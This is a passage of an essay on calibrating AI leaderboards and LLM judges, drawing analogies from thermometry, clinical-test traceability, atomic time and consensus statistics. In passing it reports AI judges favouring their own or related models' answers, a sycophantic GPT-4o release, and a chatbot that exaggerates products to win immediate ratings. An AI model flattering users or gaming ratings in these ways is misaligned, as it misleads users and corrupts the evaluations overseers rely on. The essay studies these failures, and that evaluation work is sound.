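When asked to recognise their students' answers, the judges did little better than chance, and often did worse. But a small classifier trained for the purpose identified the right student out of three 82.4 per cent of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, so hiding the models' names from a judge isn't enough to prevent leakage.

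*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that AI judges of medical answers ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 positions higher than other judges ranked them. Every judge in the panel did this, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual comparison of AI judges with human labels, most judges favoured related models more than people did, even after the researchers subtracted the excess shown by six control judges.

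### Errors that unrelated models share

Choosing a judge from another company removes the most obvious connection, but models from different companies also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

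Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A research group that replaces a weak judge with the best available one may therefore get a judge whose errors are more like those of the leading models it assesses.

Random guessing underestimates how often independent models would give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are chosen more often than others. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, accounted for this by using the other models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and how likely each wrong option was to be chosen. They still found significant dependence among 18 models from six families. The more a judge's failures coincided with another model's, the more often it accepted that model's wrong answers (a correlation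 of about 0.5). The correlation was slightly weaker on a separate set of mathematics problems.

The assumption behind AlpacaEval and similar leaderboards has been that leaving the judge out of the ranking avoids self-preference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that this is insufficient if judges also favour models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key, which overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. All of this evidence comes from questions with correct answers. There seems to be no comparable measurement for errors of taste, which are harder to define.

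### How scientists measured temperature without a trusted thermometer

Circularity does not always prevent measurement. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how scientists dealt with a similar circle. With a thermometer, we infer temperature from something visible, such as the height of a column of liquid. That requires knowing how the liquid expands as it warms, and finding that out requires a thermometer. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, meaning measurement that depends on a law.

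*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book, reproduces some of the historical data. Makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each thermometer and divided the space between them evenly. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

In the 1770s Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water and comparing each thermometer's reading with the calculated temperature of the mixture. Mercury came closest. But the calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton later disputed this, and nobody could settle the question without a thermometer they already trusted.

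In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault applied a more modest test to thermometers, requiring that instruments of the same type at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers he built from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, one mercury thermometer read 354.0 °C and another 360.5 °C. Air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of one another up to 340 °C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures.

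The test assumed almost nothing about heat, except that a body has only one temperature at a time. Regnault did use mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of his air thermometers. That was circular, but there was so little air in the tubes that errors in the mercury reading hardly mattered.

Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault's result showed only that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were right. A thermometer filled with a sulphur gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 °C near 320 °C. If several types of thermometer had each been self-consistent but disagreed with one another, Regnault's test could not have chosen between them.

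Scientists made further progress through what Chang calls epistemic iteration, which means using an imperfect standard to build a better one and then correcting the first. In one of Chang's examples, an experimenter mixes two fluids in a vessel to find the temperature of the mixture, but the vessel's own temperature affects the result. The experimenter can start with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to that temperature and repeat with fresh fluids. If the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity, each round leaves a tenth of the previous error, so an error of 10 degrees falls to 1 and then 0.1. The errors shrink because the fresh fluids provide new information each time.

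Comparing different kinds of instrument also helped. Claude Pouillet estimated the freezing point of mercury with an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which uses the voltage between two metals. The results converged near −40 °C. Because the instruments relied on different physical effects, they were less likely to share an error than three mercury thermometers would have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* warns that agreement among inaccurate measurements may otherwise reflect a shared bias.

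### Can the preference loops correct themselves?

Arena passes a simple version of Regnault's test. When Cohere entered the same model twice, the two scores agreed within their margins of error, and Chen and colleagues found that preferences between unchanged models stayed stable during 2024. But Regnault learned most by comparing thermometers made of different glass, and the equivalent for Arena would be to have different groups of people vote on the same models.

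In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each element of style influenced their voters. In the first round, lists had a weight of 0.294 (interval 0.118 to 0.485), compared with 0.031 in Arena's 2024 analysis. The gap may not come entirely from the voters, because the models also differed and the units depend on the answers in each dataset. The gap is still a reason to doubt that a style correction estimated on one crowd will work on another.

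Even a clear disagreement between two crowds would be harder to interpret than Regnault's results. If two thermometers in the same bath disagree, at least one is wrong, but two crowds can prefer different answers without either being mistaken. Their disagreement shows an error in the score only if someone has already specified whose preferences the score should represent and on which prompts.

Independent instruments are also scarce. LLM judges are trained on much of the same text as the models they assess. Exam-style tests have correct answers that don't depend on votes, but no theory predicts how much a preference score should rise when a model gets better at mathematics. The weak correlation in *RSI Arena* therefore doesn't count against the votes the way a thermocouple reading of −60 °C would have counted against Pouillet's other instruments.

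The loops differ in how much new information enters them. Validation against Arena can fail, because people vote on new models whose results the benchmark's builders didn't know in advance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found one such failure, a correlation of 0.48. Validation against Arena can expose a difference between the judge and the voters, but not a bias they share.

When a judge model grades student models trained on its outputs, the grades contain no independent information unless someone adds it. Li, Sun and colleagues tried several remedies on answers that people had already judged, and measured how much more often GPT-4's mistakes favoured its students than their opponents. The difference was 17.8 at the start, 18.3 with a different prompt, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. An adjustment based on a held-out set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

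Developers also have to act on a disagreement when they find one. When OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, it followed users' ratings over the doubts of some expert testers. The ratings were the same kind of data as the thumbs-up signal that had helped train the model, so the testers' judgments were more independent of the model than the ratings were.

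## How other fields measure without a certain primary standard

Hospitals, drug makers and timekeepers often need results that agree before anyone has a reference they fully trust. They use agreed procedures and objects, and averages of many instruments. Leaderboard operators could adapt all three methods. These methods have also failed, often because people can make instruments agree without making them accurate.

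### Where a blood test's chain ends

ISO 17511:2020, the international standard for traceability in medical testing, lets a calibration hierarchy end at the best reference available. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) describes six kinds of hierarchy.

The most complete kind of traceability chain in laboratory medicine starts with a metrology institute, which measures a substance's purity and weighs some of it into a solvent. A reference laboratory uses this solution to assign a value to pooled human plasma. A test manufacturer calibrates its in-house instruments with the plasma, then uses them to assign values to the calibrators it ships to hospitals. Each step adds uncertainty, but the patient's result traces back to SI units.

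For many substances, part of this chain doesn't exist, and something else has to serve as the top.

| Top of the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Pure material and a reference procedure | Potassium |
| Agreed procedure that defines the quantity | Alanine transaminase, a liver enzyme |
| Reference procedure tied to one particular calibrator | Proteins measured through a fragment |
| International calibrator with an assigned value | Thyrotropin, a thyroid-related hormone |
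| Harmonisation protocol | Thyrotropin, under a newer scheme |
| Manufacturer's own material | Most tests for soluble transferrin receptor |

Laboratories measure enzymes by how fast they work, which depends on the test conditions, so the laboratories need an agreed procedure. Rockwell hardness similarly depends on the cone and the load. Even common tests can have short traceability chains. In *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion for the description of metrological traceability*, Rigo-Bonnin, Díaz-Troyano and colleagues (2020) traced the results of a Barcelona hospital laboratory and could follow glucose only as far as the manufacturer's own calibrators.

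Arena's scores are closest to the last row of the table, since the votes, the rules and the model that fixes the scale are all its own. The standard requires a manufacturer in this position to specify its raw materials and the measurand, and to explain how it will keep values consistent when it replaces a batch. For Arena, this would mean specifying who votes and on what, and showing that new voters are equivalent to the old ones.

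A well-documented traceability chain doesn't guarantee that results agree. According to JCTLM's *Database Newsletter* (2021), from the committee that reviews references for medical tests, some tests claimed traceability under the original 2003 standard, but their results on patient samples disagreed widely. The 2020 revision therefore requires manufacturers to check final results on patient samples and requires total uncertainty to stay below a maximum suited to the medical use.

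### Harmonisation protocols

When no reference procedure or suitable calibrator exists, manufacturers of medical tests can still make their results agree. They all measure the same patient samples, and the organisers calculate an agreed value for each sample. Each manufacturer then works out a formula that converts its readings to the agreed values and includes the uncertainty of the conversion in its uncertainty budget. ISO 21151, the standard for these protocols, also covers how to maintain a protocol and add tests from outside the original group (ISO, 2020).

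In *A Progress Report of the IFCC Committee for Standardization of Thyroid Function Tests*, Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues (2014) recalibrated thyrotropin tests to a shared target. Eight manufacturers ran 14 tests on samples from 94 patients, and the target for each sample was the average of all the test results, calculated to limit the effect of outliers. After recalibration, variation between tests in the middle of the range fell from 9.1 to 5.9 per cent.

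The same team had a reference method for another measurement, free thyroxine, so it could see how far an average of the tests would have been from the reference values. All 13 thyroxine tests read low, by a median of 24 per cent at middle concentrations and 37 per cent at high ones. On one sample, two of the tests gave about 10.5 and 15.8 picomoles per litre. After calibration against the reference method, both would give about 19. Harmonising these two tests to their average would have made both give about 13.

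Manufacturers have been slow to adopt the new calibrations, partly because the numbers doctors use to make decisions would change. *Thyroid Stimulating Hormone and Thyroid Hormones (Triiodothyronine and Thyroxine)* reports that in 2017, results for both substances could still differ by up to 50 per cent between tests.

### Six tests for iron deficiency

Soluble transferrin receptor is a blood protein whose level rises when the body lacks iron. There is no reference procedure for measuring it. In *Assessment of WHO 07/202 reference material and human serum pools for commutability*, Lyle, Budd and colleagues (2023) compared six commercial tests on serum from 20 donors. They calculated each test's typical percentage difference from a target value. At first, these typical differences ranged from 4 per cent below the target to 204 per cent above it.

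| Calibration | Range between tests |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' own | 208% |
| World Health Organization (WHO) reference material | 55.7% |
| Ordinary serum pools | 13.8% |
| Serum pools made to a stricter protocol | 4.6% |

The WHO material contains a version of the protein made in insect cells, while pooled human serum contains the natural version. Lyle and colleagues suggest that the tests may respond differently to the two versions, although the WHO material had passed their commutability check with all six tests.

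The comparison favours the serum pools, however, because manufacturers recalibrated their instruments with the WHO material, whereas for the pools the researchers only recalculated existing results, using a line fitted to three pools per test. The target was also the average of only three of the six tests, chosen because they read the WHO material within about 20 per cent of its stated value. The range of 4.6 per cent therefore shows that the tests would agree closely with one another, but it does not show that they would measure the protein correctly.

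Recalibration also can't repair every test. Lyle and colleagues excluded one because its results didn't follow the target closely enough. They kept another, but its error still varied by 16.8 per cent from sample to sample after the best recalibration. A formula can correct a test that always reads three times too high, but not one that also responds to something else. Similarly, no conversion would reconcile two leaderboards if voters on one rewarded accuracy and voters on the other rewarded charm.

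### Units that WHO assigns

In the 1890s, doctors treated diphtheria with serum from horses, but its strength varied from batch to batch. *Applying the science of measurement to biology* (Coxon, Longstaff and Burns, 2019) describes how Paul Ehrlich, working with Emil von Behring, solved this by expressing the strength of each batch relative to one comparison serum. This led to the first international unit for a biological substance.

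WHO now establishes such units by having several laboratories test a candidate preparation with different methods. Its expert committee then assigns a number of international units to each ampoule. The number is a convention, so laboratories can treat it as exact. For antibodies to human papillomavirus, *WHO International Standards for antibodies to HPV6 HPV11 HPV31 HPV33 HPV45 HPV52 and HPV58* derives the uncertainty only from small differences in how much liquid went into each ampoule. The units for different virus types are not comparable. Similarly, a score of 1500 on Arena's text leaderboard can't be compared with 1400 on its image leaderboard.

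The ampoules of a standard eventually run out, so NIBSC, the British institute that makes many of the standards, calibrates each replacement against the current one to keep the unit as constant as possible. Strictly, though, the contents of the new ampoule redefine the unit, and the redefined unit is not formally traceable to the first standard.

Anti-Müllerian hormone, which doctors use to predict how a woman's ovaries will respond to fertility treatment, is a harder case. Tests report it in nanograms per millilitre, but Ferguson, Hockley and colleagues (2020) write in *Establishment of a WHO Reference Reagent for anti-Mullerian hormone* that the origin of this nanogram is unclear. For more than 15 years, manufacturers matched new tests to whichever existing test led the market. Benchmark builders do much the same when they validate against Arena. This matching makes tests agree, but it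 also copies any error in the original and can add new errors each time.

In the WHO study, seven laboratories measured ampoules of one preparation. The 16 methods with valid data gave contents from 282 to 1,157 nanograms, a fourfold range. The ratio between this preparation and a second one, which contained about half as much hormone, varied by 12 per cent between methods, compared with 42 per cent for the absolute amount. Most of the disagreement therefore seemed to come from differences in scale between the methods, which a shared calibrator could in principle correct.

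But the preparation behaved like patients' blood with only 6 of the 16 methods. It did so at some concentrations with 3 others and failed with the remaining 7. WHO therefore classed it as a reference reagent for investigating tests, a lower status than an international standard. Its content is stated in nanograms because doctors were used to them and because the dose of one fertility drug depends on a nanogram result from a particular test. An arbitrary unit would have avoided any claim about mass, but Ferguson and colleagues expected manufacturers to convert it back to nanograms. The official content is now 489 nanograms, a consensus value from the tests that will stand until a physical or chemical method can replace it.

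Tests for anti-Müllerian hormone also need a definition of which forms of the hormone to count, and a better calibrator can't provide one. Punchoo and Bhoora (2021), in *Variation in the Measurement of Anti-Müllerian Hormone*, explain that the hormone circulates in active and inactive forms and that current tests count both.

### An average of 450 clocks

No single clock keeps International Atomic Time. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, calculates it afterwards from about 450 atomic clocks in more than 80 institutions. The institutions can measure only the differences between clocks, so BIPM defines a weighted average:

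T = Σ wᵢ(hᵢ + cᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the reading of clock i, wᵢ its weight, and cᵢ a correction based on how the clock has been running. Without the corrections, the average would jump whenever a clock joined, left or changed weight. If a clock 10 nanoseconds ahead of the others had 1 per cent of the weight, removing it would shift the average by 0.1 nanoseconds.

BIPM weights clocks by their predictability rather than their accuracy. A clock that gains exactly a microsecond a day is useful because BIPM can subtract the gain, which it can't do for a clock that gains and loses unpredictably. BIPM also caps each clock's weight so that no single clock dominates. A leaderboard with a large but constant bias might likewise deserve more weight than one whose bias changes every month.

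Averaging cancels the clocks' independent errors but doesn't show whether they all run fast. To check that, BIPM uses a small number of primary clocks, mainly caesium fountains, which realise the definition of the second to within a few parts in 10¹⁶. It compares the average's rate with theirs and corrects any difference in tiny steps.

The average has drifted in the past because its original formula assumed that each clock's rate stayed constant between updates. Many of the clocks are hydrogen masers, whose rates change slowly, and the resulting errors didn't cancel. Comparison with the primary clocks revealed the drift, and BIPM changed the formula in 2011. Without the primary clocks, the drift could have gone undetected, because several hundred clocks can match one another and still run at a slightly wrong rate.

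BIPM also publishes how far each institution's own version of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time, differs from the calculated UTC. Institutions can keep running their own clocks, and users can convert between their times using the published differences.

### The object that could not be wrong

From 1889 to 2019, the prototype kilogram had a mass of exactly one kilogram by definition, so any drift between it and its copies counted as a change in the copies. When BIPM compared them around 1990, the copies had gained about 50 micrograms on average over a century relative to the prototype. The copies may have absorbed contaminants, or the prototype may have lost material, but the two could not be distinguished by weighing.

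BIPM rarely used the prototype, for fear of wearing it out, and did everyday calibrations with working copies. In 2014 it found that the unit it maintained through these copies had drifted by 35 micrograms since they were last compared with the prototype. It could detect and correct this error by checking the copies against the prototype, but it had no such check on the prototype itself.

Arena uses an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, as a reference standard by fixing its score at 1,114. If voters tired of its style and it lost 10 points relative to every other model, its score would stay at 1,114 and all the others would rise by 10, as if those models had improved. The gaps between the other models would not change, but comparing their scores with last year's would give the wrong result. If Arena fixed the average of 20 old models instead, the same change in one of them would shift the scale by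 only half a point.

The new definition of the kilogram no longer depends on a single object, but laboratories that realised it independently got results that differed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. Mass calibrations therefore came to rely on a consensus value.

### Calculating a consensus

Suppose three leaderboards with different voters each estimate how far model A is ahead of model B. Their estimates are 20, 5 and −10 points, each with a standard uncertainty of 5 points. The average is 5 points. If the only errors are the stated ones, the standard uncertainty of the average is 5/√3, or about 2.9 points.

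But the results are too far apart for that to be plausible. To check, weight each result xᵢ by wᵢ = 1/uᵢ², where uᵢ is its stated uncertainty, and calculate

Q = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the weighted average. For k results that differ only by their stated errors, Q should be about k − 1, which is 2 here. It is actually (15² + 0² + 15²)/25, or 18. That would happen by chance about once in 8,000 times.

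The DerSimonian–Laird method attributes the excess to a between-laboratory variance τ²:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

with τ² set to zero if the result is negative. In the example, τ² is (18 − 2)/0.08 = 200, so the leaderboards differ by a standard deviation of about 14 points beyond their sampling errors. The method then adds τ² to each result's variance and recalculates the average. Each variance becomes 25 + 200 = 225, and the uncertainty of the average becomes 15/√3, or 8.7 points. The estimate is still 5, but it is three times less certain.

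Even 8.7 may be too small, because three results are too few to estimate τ well. Multiplying 8.7 by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of ±17 points, while using the t-factor for three results gives ±37.

The method also changes how much each result counts. If one leaderboard had enough votes to reduce its uncertainty to 1 point, ordinary weighting would give it 93 per cent of the total weight. With the same τ² of 200, its share would be 36 per cent, because even a million votes from one crowd are weak evidence of how another crowd would vote.

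Metrologists combine results statistically even near the top of SI traceability chains. Rigo-Bonnin and colleagues list the DerSimonian–Laird procedure among the methods used for the potassium reference material, where it combines results from weighing and an electrical technique. The procedure treats laboratories' biases as random errors that tend to cancel, so it can't detect a bias shared by all the laboratories.

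### An exchange of frozen models

Leaderboards could run a similar comparison. The organisers might choose a panel of about 20 models whose developers have released the weights, since a model available only through a company's servers may change or disappear. They would archive the models with the software, instructions and settings, then enter the panel anonymously on several leaderboards with different voters, such as programmers, hospital staff and a representative sample of British adults. Each leaderboard would report every model's score relative to the panel's average, because the zero of each scale is arbitrary.

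The organisers would then publish a consensus value for each model, the between-platform variance, and each platform's deviation from the consensus. In the three-leaderboard example, the deviations for the gap between A and B are +15, 0 and −15. Each has a standard uncertainty of 4.1 points from sampling error, so the first and last platforms clearly differ from the consensus. If two research groups had relied on those platforms and reached opposite conclusions about A and B, they would learn that the difference in voters or prompts could explain their disagreement.

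The exchange would also help readers judge a result from a single platform. If the lead varies as much between other leaderboards as between these three, the best estimate of the lead on a fourth is 5 points, with a standard uncertainty of √(200 + 75), or 16.6, before adding that leaderboard's sampling error. At present, a reader who sees a lead of 20 ± 10 on one site has no such estimate for other sites.

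Platforms can't simply subtract a deviation measured on A and B from a new model's score. But with 20 models, each platform could fit a line that converts its scores to consensus values, as Lyle and colleagues did for each iron test with their serum pools. The organisers could test each line by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its consensus value from a line fitted to the rest. A line fitted only to terse old models might predict well for those models but badly for a verbose new one, so the panel should include a wide range of styles.

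Repeating the exchange every few months would show when a platform had changed. Because the models are frozen, any shift in the gaps between them beyond sampling error must come from the voters, the prompts or the calculation. *RSI Arena* used one unchanged chatbot in this way across two rounds of voting, but one model isn't enough to show whether voters have changed their minds about its particular style. A platform that plans to change its own method could borrow a procedure that *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies* (Shibeeb, 2026) recommends for cancer blood tests. The laboratory runs the old and new methods in parallel on the same samples, including many near the decision threshold. For a leaderboard, the near-threshold samples would be pairs of closely matched models.

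The panel's models would need replacing as newer models overtook them, because a model that loses nearly every comparison provides little information. Old and new panels should overlap for several rounds so the scale doesn't jump when a model leaves. Developers could train their models to beat the panel, which is a reason to keep some of its members secret.

The small number of leaderboards is a more serious limit. Organisers of comparisons between food laboratories face a similar problem when few laboratories take part. In *Determining Moisture Content in Milk Powder*, the organiser avoids relying on a consensus by measuring the test samples alongside a certified reference material. Nobody has a certified model to use this way, so a consensus of three or four leaderboards would depend heavily on which ones it included.

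If the platforms' voters have different preferences, τ measures a real difference between populations, and the consensus is the preference of a hypothetical population whose makeup the organisers choose when they set the weights. The organisers would have to publish and defend those weights. For some purposes, separate results for each population would be more useful than the average.

An exchange could therefore make preference scores comparable across platforms and over time, which they currently aren't, but it could not show that the preferred models were better aligned. If every crowd rewarded mild flattery, flattering models would score higher on all the platforms, and the scores would still agree, with a small τ and a narrow margin. A reference method showed that the thyroxine tests all read low, and caesium fountains provide a similar check on atomic time. A panel of frozen models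 would need a comparable check from outside the votes.

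## Human judgement as a primary standard

People might provide the outside check that a panel of frozen models needs, if they judged under better conditions than Arena's voters. Experts could examine the answers, a properly sampled group of people could replace the volunteers, or users could judge an answer after seeing how it worked in practice.

### Six tests for a candidate

JCGM's definition of a primary standard concerns only where its value comes from, but the problems with crowd votes suggest a longer list of tests for alignment:

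1. People can set its value without using the votes or the models under test.
2. They can state its uncertainty.
3. It is stable, or it drifts in a way they can measure and correct.
4. It is commutable with ordinary use, so a model that does well on the standard's samples does equally well on what people really ask.
5. Developers can't raise a model's value by training against the standard unless the model's behaviour improves.
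6. It covers what people mean by alignment, including honesty and doing what the user intended.

Metrologists seldom have to worry about training, though a seller who adds ice to shrimp is doing something similar.

### Expert adjudication

Arena's founders compared its votes with expert judgements early on. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, Berkeley graduate students, judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the crowd 73 to 83 per cent of the time, which Chiang and colleagues took as evidence that the votes were of decent quality.

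These percentages partly reflect chance agreement, which is high because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Two people who each independently pick it 85 per cent of the time will agree about three quarters of the time. The "by chance" columns show the agreement expected from the overall win rate each rater gave GPT-4-Turbo, ignoring ties.

| Raters | Llama-2-13B, actual | By chance | GPT-3.5-Turbo, actual | By chance |
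|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

In the Llama battles, the crowd agreed with the first expert no more often than would be expected by chance. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, the two experts agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. The researchers attributed the experts' disagreements mostly to prompts with no single right answer, and the crowd's additional disagreements with the experts to voters who overlooked factual errors.

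The experts also disagreed about how far GPT-4-Turbo was ahead of GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo won 76.3 per cent of the time with the crowd, 82.5 per cent with one expert and 89.4 per cent with the other. Those rates correspond to leads of 203, 269 and 370 Arena points, so the gap between the two experts (101 points) was larger than the gap between the first expert and the crowd (66 points).

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a much larger dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two experts gave different verdicts 50.1 per cent of the time. Jha then kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts. Even in this subset, the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of comparisons and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent.

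Crowd and expert raters ranked the six models in the same order, but switching from crowd to experts typically changed the gap between two models' win rates by 2.6 percentage points, or about 18 Arena points near even odds. Some of this change may be chance, because each group had only two raters. Jha estimates that a change of that size would reorder a six-model ranking 28 per cent of the time, a ten-model ranking 86 per cent of the time and a twenty-model ranking almost always. All three LLM judges in the study agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points. A judge's reported agreement with humans therefore depends partly on which raters the builders hired.

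"Expert" is also a loose term. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) applied it to 58 labellers who were mostly graduate students. More senior panels don't necessarily agree more often. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers, from PhD students to faculty, compared AI-written research ideas. Those who reviewed the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8 per cent of the time, while Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was about 0.60. The two figures would be consistent if most disagreements were between a tie and a preference.

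Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, says it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them, and it calls those votes wrong. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who reviewed them. MultiPref's experts disagreed with each other almost as often, so even if the 52 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the voters were wrong.

One of Surge AI's two examples is hard to dispute. A voter preferred an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch pan, which has nearly twice the area. Independent evidence supports the milder claim that crowds are often careless. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that crowd workers agreed less with the original human coders (alpha of 0.199) than language models did (alpha of 0.329), although the tasks were text labelling, not preference voting.

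Experts come closest to a primary standard on questions like the cake pan one, which a checker can settle with a ruler and some arithmetic instead of preference votes, much as a chemist finds a pipette's volume by weighing water. Other checkers can repeat the measurement, and a charming tone doesn't improve a model's result. But this works only for the factual part of an answer. On tone, or on whether to send an angry resignation letter, the expert can only offer another preference, and the person who wrote the prompt knows better what they wanted.

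### Representative panels

A panel replaces whoever visits a website with people recruited to match a population. Recruiters set quotas for characteristics such as age and ethnicity, and statisticians then correct the remaining imbalance by weighting, a step called post-stratification. If W_g is group g's share of the population and p_g the share of that group preferring model A, then

population preference for A = Σ W_g p_g

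Suppose 1,000 people vote, 800 of them under 35. Model A gets 60 per cent of the younger votes and 40 per cent of the older ones, so it wins overall with 56 per cent. If only 30 per cent of the population is under 35, weighting the votes to match the population gives A 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 46 per cent, and it loses. The margin of error grows from ±3.1 to ±4.9 points, because the 200 older voters now carry 70 per cent of the weight.

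Weighting can correct only for characteristics that someone recorded. If the older people who visit Arena are mostly retired programmers, giving them more weight doesn't make them typical of their age group. Quotas have the same weakness in a milder form, because paid panels also consist of people who signed up.

The largest panel study of this kind is HUMAINE, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026). The researchers recruited 23,404 people from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two unnamed models at once for at least three turns and compared them. The analysis gives every model a general strength plus adjustments for participants' age, ethnicity and politics, then averages the adjustments, weighting them by census shares.

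Model rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Many of the 28 models had similar scores, so a small difference in taste could move a model several places. All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and stands to gain if labs want more panels. The data are public, so other researchers can check the results. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used a later version of the data, with 174,000 votes, to study groups with opposite preferences.

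Panels also differ in what they talk about. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including census-matched samples of 300 each from the US and the UK. Background had some influence on which topics people raised, although every topic attracted a mixture of people. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They rated the importance of alignment with values at 54 on average, with opinions spread across the scale. All the participants spoke English, and *PLURAL* (2026) criticises the dataset as skewed towards Western countries and limited in its diversity of values.

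Human judgement is also limited by the answers people can choose between. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to each everyday prompt, including three that the researchers had selected to express different values. For example, someone grieving might get a religious reply or a secular one. Preferences varied widely within every country. Yet when 21 leading models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and individualist, a position that matched only 41 per cent of the human preferences. In most cases, four answers from one model included no traditional one.

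A perfectly representative panel that votes on ordinary model outputs may therefore never have the chance to choose the religious reply. The panel is independent of Arena's votes but still depends on the models, because they write the options. Zhang and colleagues got more variety by asking one model to write four answers with diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets containing a traditional answer from 15 to 60 per cent.

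Coverage is a harder problem. When HUMAINE asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, 65 per cent of the verdicts were ties, compared with 10 per cent when it asked which model was better overall. People apparently can't judge much about a model's honesty or safety from a chat about recipes or sport. Better sampling doesn't address this, and it probably doesn't keep flattery from influencing the verdicts either.

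### Judgement after the fact

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) asked 200 people to shop with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot. The buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. One version of the chatbot had trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings, and the other on ratings they gave after seeing an outcome.

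| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Later rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Later ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings of the two chatbots were indistinguishable, while the later ratings differed by more than a point. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a chatbot can influence what customers expect but not what the television can do, so exaggeration raises ratings only if customers give them before they find out. This makes later judgement harder to exploit in training. But the experiment had an unambiguous outcome within minutes, which career advice rarely does.

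A small field study suggests that something similar happens in ordinary use. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate AI conversations, then asked again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of 71 pairs of ratings and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that it had been repealed. The evidence is weak because the fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045), trust was one of five measures tested, and no comparison group rated answers twice without using them.

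Longer delays introduce a different error. If a rating falls over six months, part of the drop may reflect rising standards, which Chen and colleagues found among Arena's voters. Asking people which of two answers served them better would avoid much of this problem, but few people act on two pieces of advice at once.

People's general descriptions of what they want from an AI seem steadier than their judgements of particular chatbots. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them the descriptions they had written of how an AI should behave. Ninety-two per cent agreed that their description still held, though nearly half made small edits when given the chance. Within a single session, the same people rated and ranked four chatbots after the same conversations, and the two methods produced the same favourite only 68.8 per cent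 of the time. Written descriptions could therefore be a steadier starting point than votes, but someone still has to judge whether an answer fits them.

None of these experiments had people discuss the answers with one another before judging again, so they leave open what group deliberation would add.

### Estimating error without an answer key

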